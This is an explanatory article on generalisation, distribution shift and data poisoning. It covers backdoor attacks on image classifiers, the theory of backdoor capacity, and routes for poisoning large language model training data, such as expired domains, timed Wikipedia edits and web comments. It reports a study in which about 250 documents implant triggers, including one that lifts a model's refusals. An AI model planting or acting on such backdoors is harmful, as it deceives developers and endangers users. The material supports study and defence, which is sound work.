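# Data poisoning, distribution shift and the generalisation of deep networks

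## Generalisation and the assumption that training and deployment data match

Generalisation is the ability of a trained model to do well on data that played no part in its training. A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical operations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which may number in the millions or billions, and training sets them using examples. People then use the network on new inputs and expect it to work because they expect those inputs to resemble the training examples.

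That expectation can fail during training or in deployment. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it encounters in use. It can occur without an attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another.

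### Risk, training and the held-out test

CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset, holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. An input x is one image, a label y is its class, and a classifier f is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. The theory assumes a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which determines how often each kind of image appears and how often it carries each label. P is unknown, and is an idealisation of whatever process produces the data.

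A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss under P, written R_P(f), and with the 0–1 loss this is just the probability that f misclassifies a random example. Since P is unknown, so is the risk. What anyone can compute is the training error R_S(f), the average loss over a sample S of n training examples:

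R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing the f that makes this average as small as possible. For a deep network the usual method is gradient descent. The training program computes the loss on a few examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower that loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. (The 0–1 loss has no slope to follow, so training uses a smooth substitute.)

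A low training error is weak evidence by itself that f generalises, because the training procedure chose f using those same examples. Practitioners therefore hold back a test set. As long as nobody uses it to choose f, the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of R_P(f). With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*).

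All of this assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each example is drawn independently from the same distribution, whether it appears in the training set, in the test set or after deployment. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, which seems right.

### Three distributions

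Dropping the assumption means keeping three distributions apart. P is the clean source, the distribution that the training data are supposed to come from. Q is the deployment distribution, which produces the inputs and labels that the model meets in use. P′ is the poisoned source:

P′ = (1−ε)P + εN

Here N is a distribution the attacker chooses and ε is the poison rate, so at ε = 0.01 about one training example in a hundred comes from the attacker. There is no poisoning if P′ = P and no shift if Q = P, and the i.i.d. assumption requires both equalities. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) draw the same three-way distinction in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, where contamination happens before anyone fits the model and shift happens afterwards.

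Mixtures of this form go back to Peter Huber in 1964, and they simplify what an attacker can do. The attacker fixes N without looking at the clean examples, and the number of bad examples equals εn only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts Huber's adversary, who can only add points, with a stronger one who inspects the sample first and can also modify it. Someone who relabels carefully chosen photographs in an existing dataset is an adversary of the stronger kind. The mixture is still the most convenient starting point because it makes the arithmetic below exact.

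### Where the error comes from

Suppose for now that the training data are clean. Then the error in deployment splits as follows, for any f whatever:

R_Q(f) = R_S(f) + [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, the extra error on fresh data from the same source as the training data. The second is the shift gap, the extra error from changing the source. A network with 0% training error, 5% error on fresh data from P and 25% error in deployment has a generalisation gap of 5 percentage points and a shift gap of 20.

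| Quantity | Value | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, R_S(f) | 0% | The training data |
| In-distribution error, R_P(f) | 5% | Held-out labelled data from P |
| Deployment error, R_Q(f) | 25% | Labelled data from Q |

A held-out test on data from P gives an error of 5% here, and would do so whether the deployment error were 6% or 90%. A larger test set from P narrows the confidence interval around the 5% but does not reveal the other 20 points of error in deployment.

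Now let someone poison the training data. The sample S comes from P′, and training produces a different f. If the developers split their test set off from the same contaminated pool, they are estimating R_P′(f), and because P′ is a mixture,

R_P′(f) = (1−ε)R_P(f) + εR_N(f)

With the 0–1 loss, R_P′(f) and R_P(f) can therefore differ by at most ε. For example, if ε = 1%, a network that misclassifies 5% of clean data but has learned the attacker's pattern well enough to match the label of every example from N has an error of 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 0% = 4.95% on the contaminated test, slightly lower than its error on clean data.

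Poisoning 1% of the training data may do more than 1% of harm, because the bound compares two measurements of one finished network, whereas the poison affects which network training produces. When estimating an average, for example, the harm depends on the estimation rule as well as the poison rate. Vepakomma notes in *Robustness in train and test time* that a single malicious value, if it is large enough, can drag the mean of a sample arbitrarily far from the true mean, while the median of the same sample stays close to the middle of the genuine data.

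Whether a held-out test detects poisoning depends on which inputs the poisoning affects. If it raises ordinary error from 5% to 30%, a test on clean data from P will show the increase, and even a test on contaminated data will give a figure within ε of the correct one. Neither test will show damage confined to inputs that almost never occur under P. A backdoor does this kind of damage, because the planted behaviour appears only when an input contains a particular feature. The attacker supplies such inputs at deployment, so the harm falls in the shift gap even though its cause is in the training data.

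The shift gap can appear without an attacker or a visible change of setting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error was far too small to explain this. A decade of tuning models against the same test images does not explain it either. That should have left the newest models with the least real progress, but each point gained on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. If even careful replication gives Q ≠ P, exact equality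 is not a safe assumption in ordinary use.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The generalisation gap is puzzling even with no attacker and no shift. The best-known puzzle comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any training settings. Although the labels no longer had any relation to the images, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random training labels.

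A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including wrongly labelled ones. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, whether accidental or deliberate. Zhang and colleagues also tried intermediate amounts of noise, giving each image a random label with some probability p. (In the notation above, N then pairs real images with random labels, and p corresponds to ε.) The networks interpolated at every p, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. They fitted the noise but still learned from whatever signal remained.

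Why was this a problem for theory? Classical guarantees bound the generalisation gap by limiting how many functions the training procedure can choose among. In the simplest version, which Zhao proves, training chooses among M functions, and with probability at least 1−δ every one of them satisfies

|R_P(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ √[(log 2M + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights. With each counted as a 32-bit number and n = 50,000, the right-hand side is about 19, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds can never exceed 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label results also rule out the assumption that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of those functions. A small enough subset would force training error to be close to risk. Since no function can have a risk below 90% on random ten-way labels, training error would have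 had to be near 90%, but it was zero.

The same architecture, trained with the same recipe, reached zero training error in both cases, but its test error was about 14% in one and 90% in the other. The difference therefore can't be explained by how well the network fit its training data.

### What has been learned since

Much is known about how deep networks generalise, though people disagree about how much of it counts as an explanation. Benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data exactly with little damage to test error, is not unique to deep networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a 150th-order polynomial whose higher-order terms carry heavier penalties. The polynomial fits a simple curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise. Linear models also show double descent, in which test error falls as models grow, rises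 around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

Wilson also points to bounds that replace the count M with a weight assigned to each function before training. Functions with shorter descriptions get more weight. These bounds can be useful even for a network with millions of parameters, if the trained network compresses well. One such bound puts the error of a CIFAR-10 network at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking.

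Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen scheme, an assumption about the learning problem that the theorem does not supply. The bounds are still valid, but it remains an open question why natural data so often let networks find compressible solutions. Researchers also disagree about what steers training towards such solutions. The leading explanation has been a built-in bias of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time), but *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) lists studies in which that bias did not help.

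Two limits matter for poisoning. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign interpolation in neural networks concerns data with many more dimensions than examples, and fitting the noise can be harmful when the dimension stays fixed. The noise in the Zhang experiments was also random, whereas an attacker chooses N to do damage, so a network that tolerates random errors with a modest loss of accuracy isn't guaranteed to tolerate an attacker's errors as well.

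### Regularisation, normalisation and robustness

Regularisation is anything in training that restricts or biases which function the network learns from among those that fit the data. A penalty on large weights is a common example. Some authors, including Sterkenburg and colleagues, use the word only for methods that give up some fit for simplicity, but the wider sense is more useful here because it also covers preferences among functions that fit equally well. In the random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that explicit regularisation improved test accuracy but was "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

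A normalisation layer rescales a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, to a standard mean and spread. Engineers add such layers mainly to make training stable. During training, batch normalisation does this rescaling using the mean and spread of the activations across a group of inputs that the network processes together.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The change to an image may be too small for a person to notice. Unlike poisoning, this attack does not change the training data or the weights.

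Robust generalisation means low risk on every distribution in a stated set U, not only on P. The worst-case risk, which is the largest value of R_Q(f) for any Q in U, must therefore be small. The term has no definite meaning until U is specified. If U contains every distribution, the goal is impossible, because for any classifier there is a distribution that gives every input a label other than the one the classifier picks, making the worst-case risk 100%. If U contains only P, robust generalisation is the same as ordinary generalisation. Zhao warns that U may also be too narrow to include the shift that occurs, and suggests building it from categories that can be listed in advance, such as hospitals, regions, time periods or groups of users. The network in the worked example has a worst-case risk of 5% when U contains only P, and 25% when U also includes Q.

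## Poisoned training data: lower accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors

In the mixture P′ = (1−ε)P + εN, the attacker chooses N. Choosing it well is hard, because the attacker controls some of the data but not the weights. The developer trains the network later, and the poison matters only through what that training produces. Data poisoning is therefore one optimisation problem with another inside it. Write D for the clean training examples, D_p for the poisoned ones and θ for the weights. The attacker looks for

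the D_p that minimises A(θ*), where θ* minimises the average training loss on D and D_p together

A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The inner problem is ordinary empirical risk minimisation, so the developer does nothing unusual. An exact solution would require computing how a small change to one training image alters the weights after thousands of gradient steps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls this intractable for deep networks, and practical attacks use approximations.

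### Three aims and a constraint on labels

Different choices of A give different attacks, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) sorts them into three types. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, so A falls as the average loss on ordinary test data rises. A targeted attack causes an error on one chosen input. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a luggage scanner that classifies one particular bag as safe. In a backdoor attack, A averages over all inputs that carry the trigger, each paired with the label the attacker wants. The attacker also tries to keep accuracy high on clean inputs.

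The attacker may also face a constraint on labels. A dirty-label attack can use wrongly labelled examples, but in a clean-label attack every poisoned example must look correctly labelled to a human checker. An attacker faces this constraint if they can upload photographs to a website but can't control how the dataset's owner labels them. Researchers usually enforce it with a numerical limit on changes to each image, for instance by letting no colour value change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

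Nobody chooses the errors in accidental label noise, so they don't push the model towards any particular behaviour. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares random label errors with a backdoor at the same rates. Khan and Abusaqer trained three classical models (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, none of them a deep network) on 8,000 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They either gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label, or stamped a small white square on the same share of images and labelled those as class 0. The random errors lowered accuracy by at most 7.1 points. The backdoor lowered it by at most 3.3 points, and its attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. A model can therefore tolerate random errors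 well and still be vulnerable to a backdoor. The random forest lost less than one point of accuracy to random errors even at 20%, but the backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered images.

An adversarial example requires access only to the test input, and a targeted poisoning attack requires access only to the training data. A backdoor attack requires access to both, but the attacker does not have to choose in advance which inputs to use the backdoor on.

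### Attacks on image classifiers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early demonstration of a backdoor in a deep network. Their attacker is a company that trains a network for a customer, so it can change the training settings as well as the data. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in ordinary images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

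Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on the picture on the sticker. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

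A person looking through that training set could notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. Geiping and colleagues showed that a targeted attack can work without wrong labels. Their method, gradient matching, imitates the effect of adding the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label, which the network would learn because deep networks can fit arbitrary labels. Attackers make faint changes to images that already have the label they want the network to give the target, so that the combined gradient of these images points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Each training step that fits the poisoned images then also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the target.

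Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the wrong answer falls at every step if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Alignment is the harder condition to meet, because the attacker arranges it for only one set of weights and training passes through many. In their experiments, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training. They altered one ImageNet training image in 2,000 (a poison rate of 0.05%), changing no colour value by more than 8 steps. A ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, then misclassified the target as planned in 80% of runs. They also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its model from the user, using twice the poison rate and larger changes to the images. The service ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs.

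Poisoning attacks can be much less effective outside the settings they were designed for. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four earlier attacks, two targeted and two backdoor, with success rates of 69% to 92% in settings like those of the original papers. They then changed the settings one at a time. When the victim used stochastic gradient descent with momentum (a common variant in which each step carries over part of the earlier ones) and standard data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), one targeted attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and the other's from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target photograph cut the first attack's success rate to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat.

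In their common benchmark, with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 and a network trained from scratch, all four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time. The original success rates therefore depended heavily on convenient experimental choices, though a real threat remained. The success of gradient matching also depends on what the attacker knows. In tests by Geiping and colleagues on the same benchmark, poison designed on a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against new ResNet-18 networks and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. When they prepared the poison on a mixture of architectures, the success rate against VGG11 rose to 35%.

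Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to measuring the attacker's budget by the poison rate. When they held the rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied with no consistent trend. Comparisons between attacks therefore need the number of poisoned examples as well as the percentage, especially for language models.

Recent results suggest that backdoors are harder to plant when the attacker can't use wrong labels. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two clean-label backdoors succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, and the experimenters raised that share to half for their main comparison. For other designs, poisoning 1% of the whole dataset is enough. At that rate, the attack in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) succeeded on 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while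 the model's accuracy on clean images was 90.6%.

How easily an attacker can plant a backdoor also depends on the task. An object detector has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them, and *BadDet+* (2026) reports that poisoned data alone could not reliably make detectors overlook an object. The attacker also had to interfere with the training procedure. An earlier attack that makes detectors misname objects worked through data alone on only two architectures, and only at poison rates above 50%. It is fair to say that backdoors are easy to plant in image classifiers when the attacker can use wrong labels, but this is much less true in other settings.

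### Data made unlearnable on purpose

Some people poison their own data to discourage strangers from training networks on it. A photographer, for example, can add faint noise to every picture they publish online so that a network trained on the collection does badly on ordinary photographs. This is a clean-label indiscriminate attack with a poison rate of 100%.

The owner doesn't know which network the stranger will train. The neural tangent generalisation attack therefore replaces the network in the inner problem with a mathematical approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide networks change during training. The owner can then estimate the result of training without knowing the architecture. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, tested this method against other attacks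 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

| Noise added to the training images | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, adversarial training | Training accuracy of a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 85 | 48.0 |
| Neural tangent | 55.3 | 83.4 | 99.8 |
| Error-minimising | 30.8 | 72.4 | 100.0 |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.9 | 51.1 | 77.8 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2 | 12.2 | 100.0 |
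| Autoregressive | 58.0 | 79.9 | 48.8 |

Error-minimising noise makes the training loss small in advance, so the network has little left to learn from the picture. The one-pixel method changes one pixel in each image, in a way that depends on the class. The last column suggests why such methods work. A linear model can fit only about half the labels of the clean images but almost all of them once the noise is added, so the training labels are far easier to learn from the noise than from the content of the pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because autoregressive noise also damages the network but barely helps a linear model fit the labels.

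Adversarial training means training on images that the developer has altered, within a small limit, to maximise the loss. It undoes most of the neural tangent method's protection. (The two test columns come from different architectures, so small differences between them mean little.) Remedies that take less computation also work. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite an experiment in which removing the linearly separable part of the noise raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 41% to 82%. The neural tangent method therefore protects a data owner only against people who don't suspect the noise is there.

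### Why overall accuracy is hard to damage

Attackers who control only a small part of the data have had much less success at lowering accuracy. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that existing attacks that use only the training data often fail against deep networks. A stronger attack, reported in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), added three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. It lowered accuracy by 1.11 points for a small network on MNIST and by 5.54 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

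Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose a learner could find the classifier f with the lowest possible risk on the contaminated source P′, using the 0–1 loss, and let f* be the best classifier for the clean source P. On P′, f does no worse than f*, whose risk there is at most (1−ε)R_P(f*) + ε. The clean part of f's own risk on P′ is (1−ε)R_P(f). Putting these together gives

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(f*) + ε/(1−ε)

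With three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, ε/(1−ε) is 0.03, so this ideal learner loses at most 3 points of accuracy. Real training minimises a smooth loss on a finite sample, so an attacker can do more damage. The 5.54 points lost on CIFAR-10 are above the limit, but not far above it.

Lu and colleagues identify a second obstacle. Suppose the attacker has particular damaging weights w in mind. Training can settle at w only if the gradients from the clean and poisoned examples cancel there:

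(1−ε) × [average clean gradient at w] + ε × [average poisoned gradient at w] = 0

In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, a poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 to this balance along the direction of w. If the clean examples contribute 0.028 each on average in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones to produce w. Linear regression with a squared loss has no such limit, so a single extreme example can contribute any amount.

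Lu and colleagues compared the poisoning attack on the MNIST network with an attack that overwrites the weights directly. Overwriting lowered accuracy by 24.8 points while changing the weights by a smaller relative amount than the poisoning did. Damaging weights therefore exist near the original ones, but the poisoned data did not lead training to them.

The threshold disappears for weights w that classify every clean example correctly. In logistic regression, the clean data's contribution along w then has the opposite sign, and any positive amount of poison can be enough if the attacker can use inputs of any size. Such weights are what an attacker planting a backdoor wants, but they are useless for lowering accuracy.

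### The unused direction

A model can classify all clean data correctly and still contain a backdoor, as a three-dimensional example shows. Let every clean input have the form (x₁, x₂, 0), with label +1 if x₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative. A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and outputs the sign. The weights (1, 0, 0) classify all clean data correctly.

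Now the attacker adds the point (−1, 0, 5) with the label +1. The old weights give it a score of −1, which has the wrong sign. The weights (1, 0, 1) give it −1 + 5 = 4, which has the right sign. On a clean input, the new weights give x₁ + 0 = x₁, the same score as before, so no amount of clean test data would reveal a difference between the two classifiers. But anyone who sets the third coordinate of an input to 5 now gets the answer +1 whenever x₁ is above −5.

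One poisoned point does not guarantee this. The weights (1, 0, 0.3) also fit that point, with a score of 0.5, but still give the correct answer, −1, on the triggered input (−3, 0, 5). To force w₃ higher, the attacker has to add poisoned points with other values of x₁. The number needed depends on how reliable the backdoor must be. It does not depend on the number of clean examples, because they have a zero in the third coordinate and so do not constrain w₃. Gu and colleagues' attack on MNIST similarly placed the trigger in a corner that is dark in the clean images.

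The attack needs many more poisoned examples if the clean data leave no spare direction. For example, the clean inputs might fill a cube, with each coordinate spread evenly between −1 and 1. Weights of the form (1, 0, w₃) then fit the poisoned point only if w₃ is above 0.2, which means they misclassify more than 5% of the clean data (the fraction is w₃/4 for w₃ up to 1). A learner that minimises the number of training errors will therefore misclassify the poisoned point unless the attacker supplies copies of it amounting to about 5% of the clean examples. The copies must outnumber the clean examples that the learner would misclassify by fitting them, much as poisoned data must outweigh clean data in an attack on overall accuracy.

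### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, state this contrast as a theorem. The learner chooses from a class H of classifiers, and h* is the correct classifier. H can memorise k separate regions of the input space on top of h* if, for every way of assigning labels to the regions, some classifier in H gives each region its assigned label and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such regions exist. A region counts for a backdoor only if a permitted trigger can move inputs from the attacked class into it.

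If this capacity is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. If it is 0, none does. Manoj and Blum prove both directions under the following conditions:

- There are two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and H contains the correct classifier.
- The learner uses empirical risk minimisation.
- The trigger leaves an input's true label unchanged.
- Some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and the attack works however many clean examples the learner collects.

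Because of the last condition, the impossibility half of the theorem rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact. In the cube the capacity is 0, yet an attacker with enough poisoned points could still plant a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose clean data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s when the trigger may add any fixed vector. In the example above, this bound is 3 − 2 = 1. If there are enough spare dimensions and the clean classes are well separated, a random direction works with high probability, so an attacker need not know which directions are spare. Capacity can also be positive without spare dimensions. Manoj and Blum give a one-dimensional example in which clean data cover the whole space, but the learner's class allows more changes of label along the line than the correct classifier needs.

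The theorem also bounds the number of poisoned examples. It is of the order of

[V + log(1/δ)] / ε_adv

where ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear. As the clean dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples continues to suffice and the poison rate falls towards zero.

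To apply this to deep networks, we need evidence that they have memorisation capacity, which requires a classifier that fits the extra regions and remains correct on clean data. Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels, but that doesn't show they can do both. The high clean accuracies in the backdoor experiments are better evidence that image networks have this capacity, at least approximately.

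V can be large, so the bound may require many poisoned examples. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one can be enough if it is extreme. Their linear classifier minimises ½‖w‖² + C × [total training loss], where the first term penalises large weights and C sets the weight of the training loss relative to that penalty. A single poisoned point along an unused direction plants the backdoor once its distance from the origin exceeds 1/√C, and the optimal classifier's predictions on clean data do not change. A stronger penalty means a smaller C, so the point has to lie further out.

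If the clean data use every direction, the attacker can pick one at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example, and a point far enough along it still outweighs them. The attacker needs to know the size of the dataset, a limit on the size of clean inputs and the training settings, but not any individual training example. Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to networks with several layers, assuming that the layers are wide and that training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. In their experiments, which included MNIST and CIFAR-10, poison much smaller than the proofs require achieved a 100% success rate. They did not examine whether a filter for unusual training examples would have caught the poison.

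## Poisoning large language models

According to Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data. If the same holds for large language models, it matters a great deal, because they have the largest training sets. A language model is a deep network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token and adding it to the text.

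Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example requests with good answers, and continues with methods that reward it for giving answers people prefer or for completing tasks.

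Outside text can enter during both pretraining and post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that access to the post-training data allows stronger attacks, but that companies often check those data by hand. (This is a different group from the one that ran the random-label experiments.) Pretraining datasets are too large to check by hand, and they include text from the web, where anyone can write.

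### From the web to the training set

Content published on the web doesn't always end up in a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an attacker to make sure that it does. The first relies on the fact that many image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. The captions don't change, so the attacker controls only the image in each example.

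The second method works on text. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, which dataset builders use. The snapshot program visits the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a given article and edit that article just before. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

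Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read, however. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training set as a product of three probabilities:

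0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first is the share of pages with comments, out of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The second is the share of comments that survived when software extracted the plain text from a page. The third is the share of surviving comments that passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality. An attacker who tried every page would get poison into about 0.13% of documents, nearly twice Wikipedia's share. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route for poisoning because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

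The first factor is probably too high. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on real websites, so the estimate leaves out any protection against automated posting that is not visible in the page itself. The third factor comes from a single set of filters, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

### 250 documents

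Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply a billion poisoned tokens for a trillion-token training set. If attackers always needed to poison the same fraction of the data, attacks would become less practical as training sets grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of available computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of these eight setups three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, producing 72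 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the output was noticeably degraded.

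The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made no visible difference to the attack. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in the models' training, after they had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

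Souly and colleagues then checked whether the way the poison is spread through training matters. For this they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training did not matter either. Copies taken about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining all learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison, when the researchers kept the size of the training steps the same. (A batch is the group of examples that a network processes in one training step.)

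The attack unexpectedly required slightly more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one step wastes some of them. An attacker whose documents are scattered at random through a huge dataset does not have this problem.

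Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. After at least 1,700 clean steps, its success rate had fallen by different amounts depending on how the poison had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and did not try to generalise from them.

They found similar results in fine-tuning, where developers often collect data from outside contractors whom an attacker might infiltrate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80% for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

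The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, making each training step 16 times larger cut the number of poisoned examples the attack needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered, because when all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

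### Where clean data makes a difference

The poison rate still matters in some settings. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of a different fine-tuning attack tracked the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

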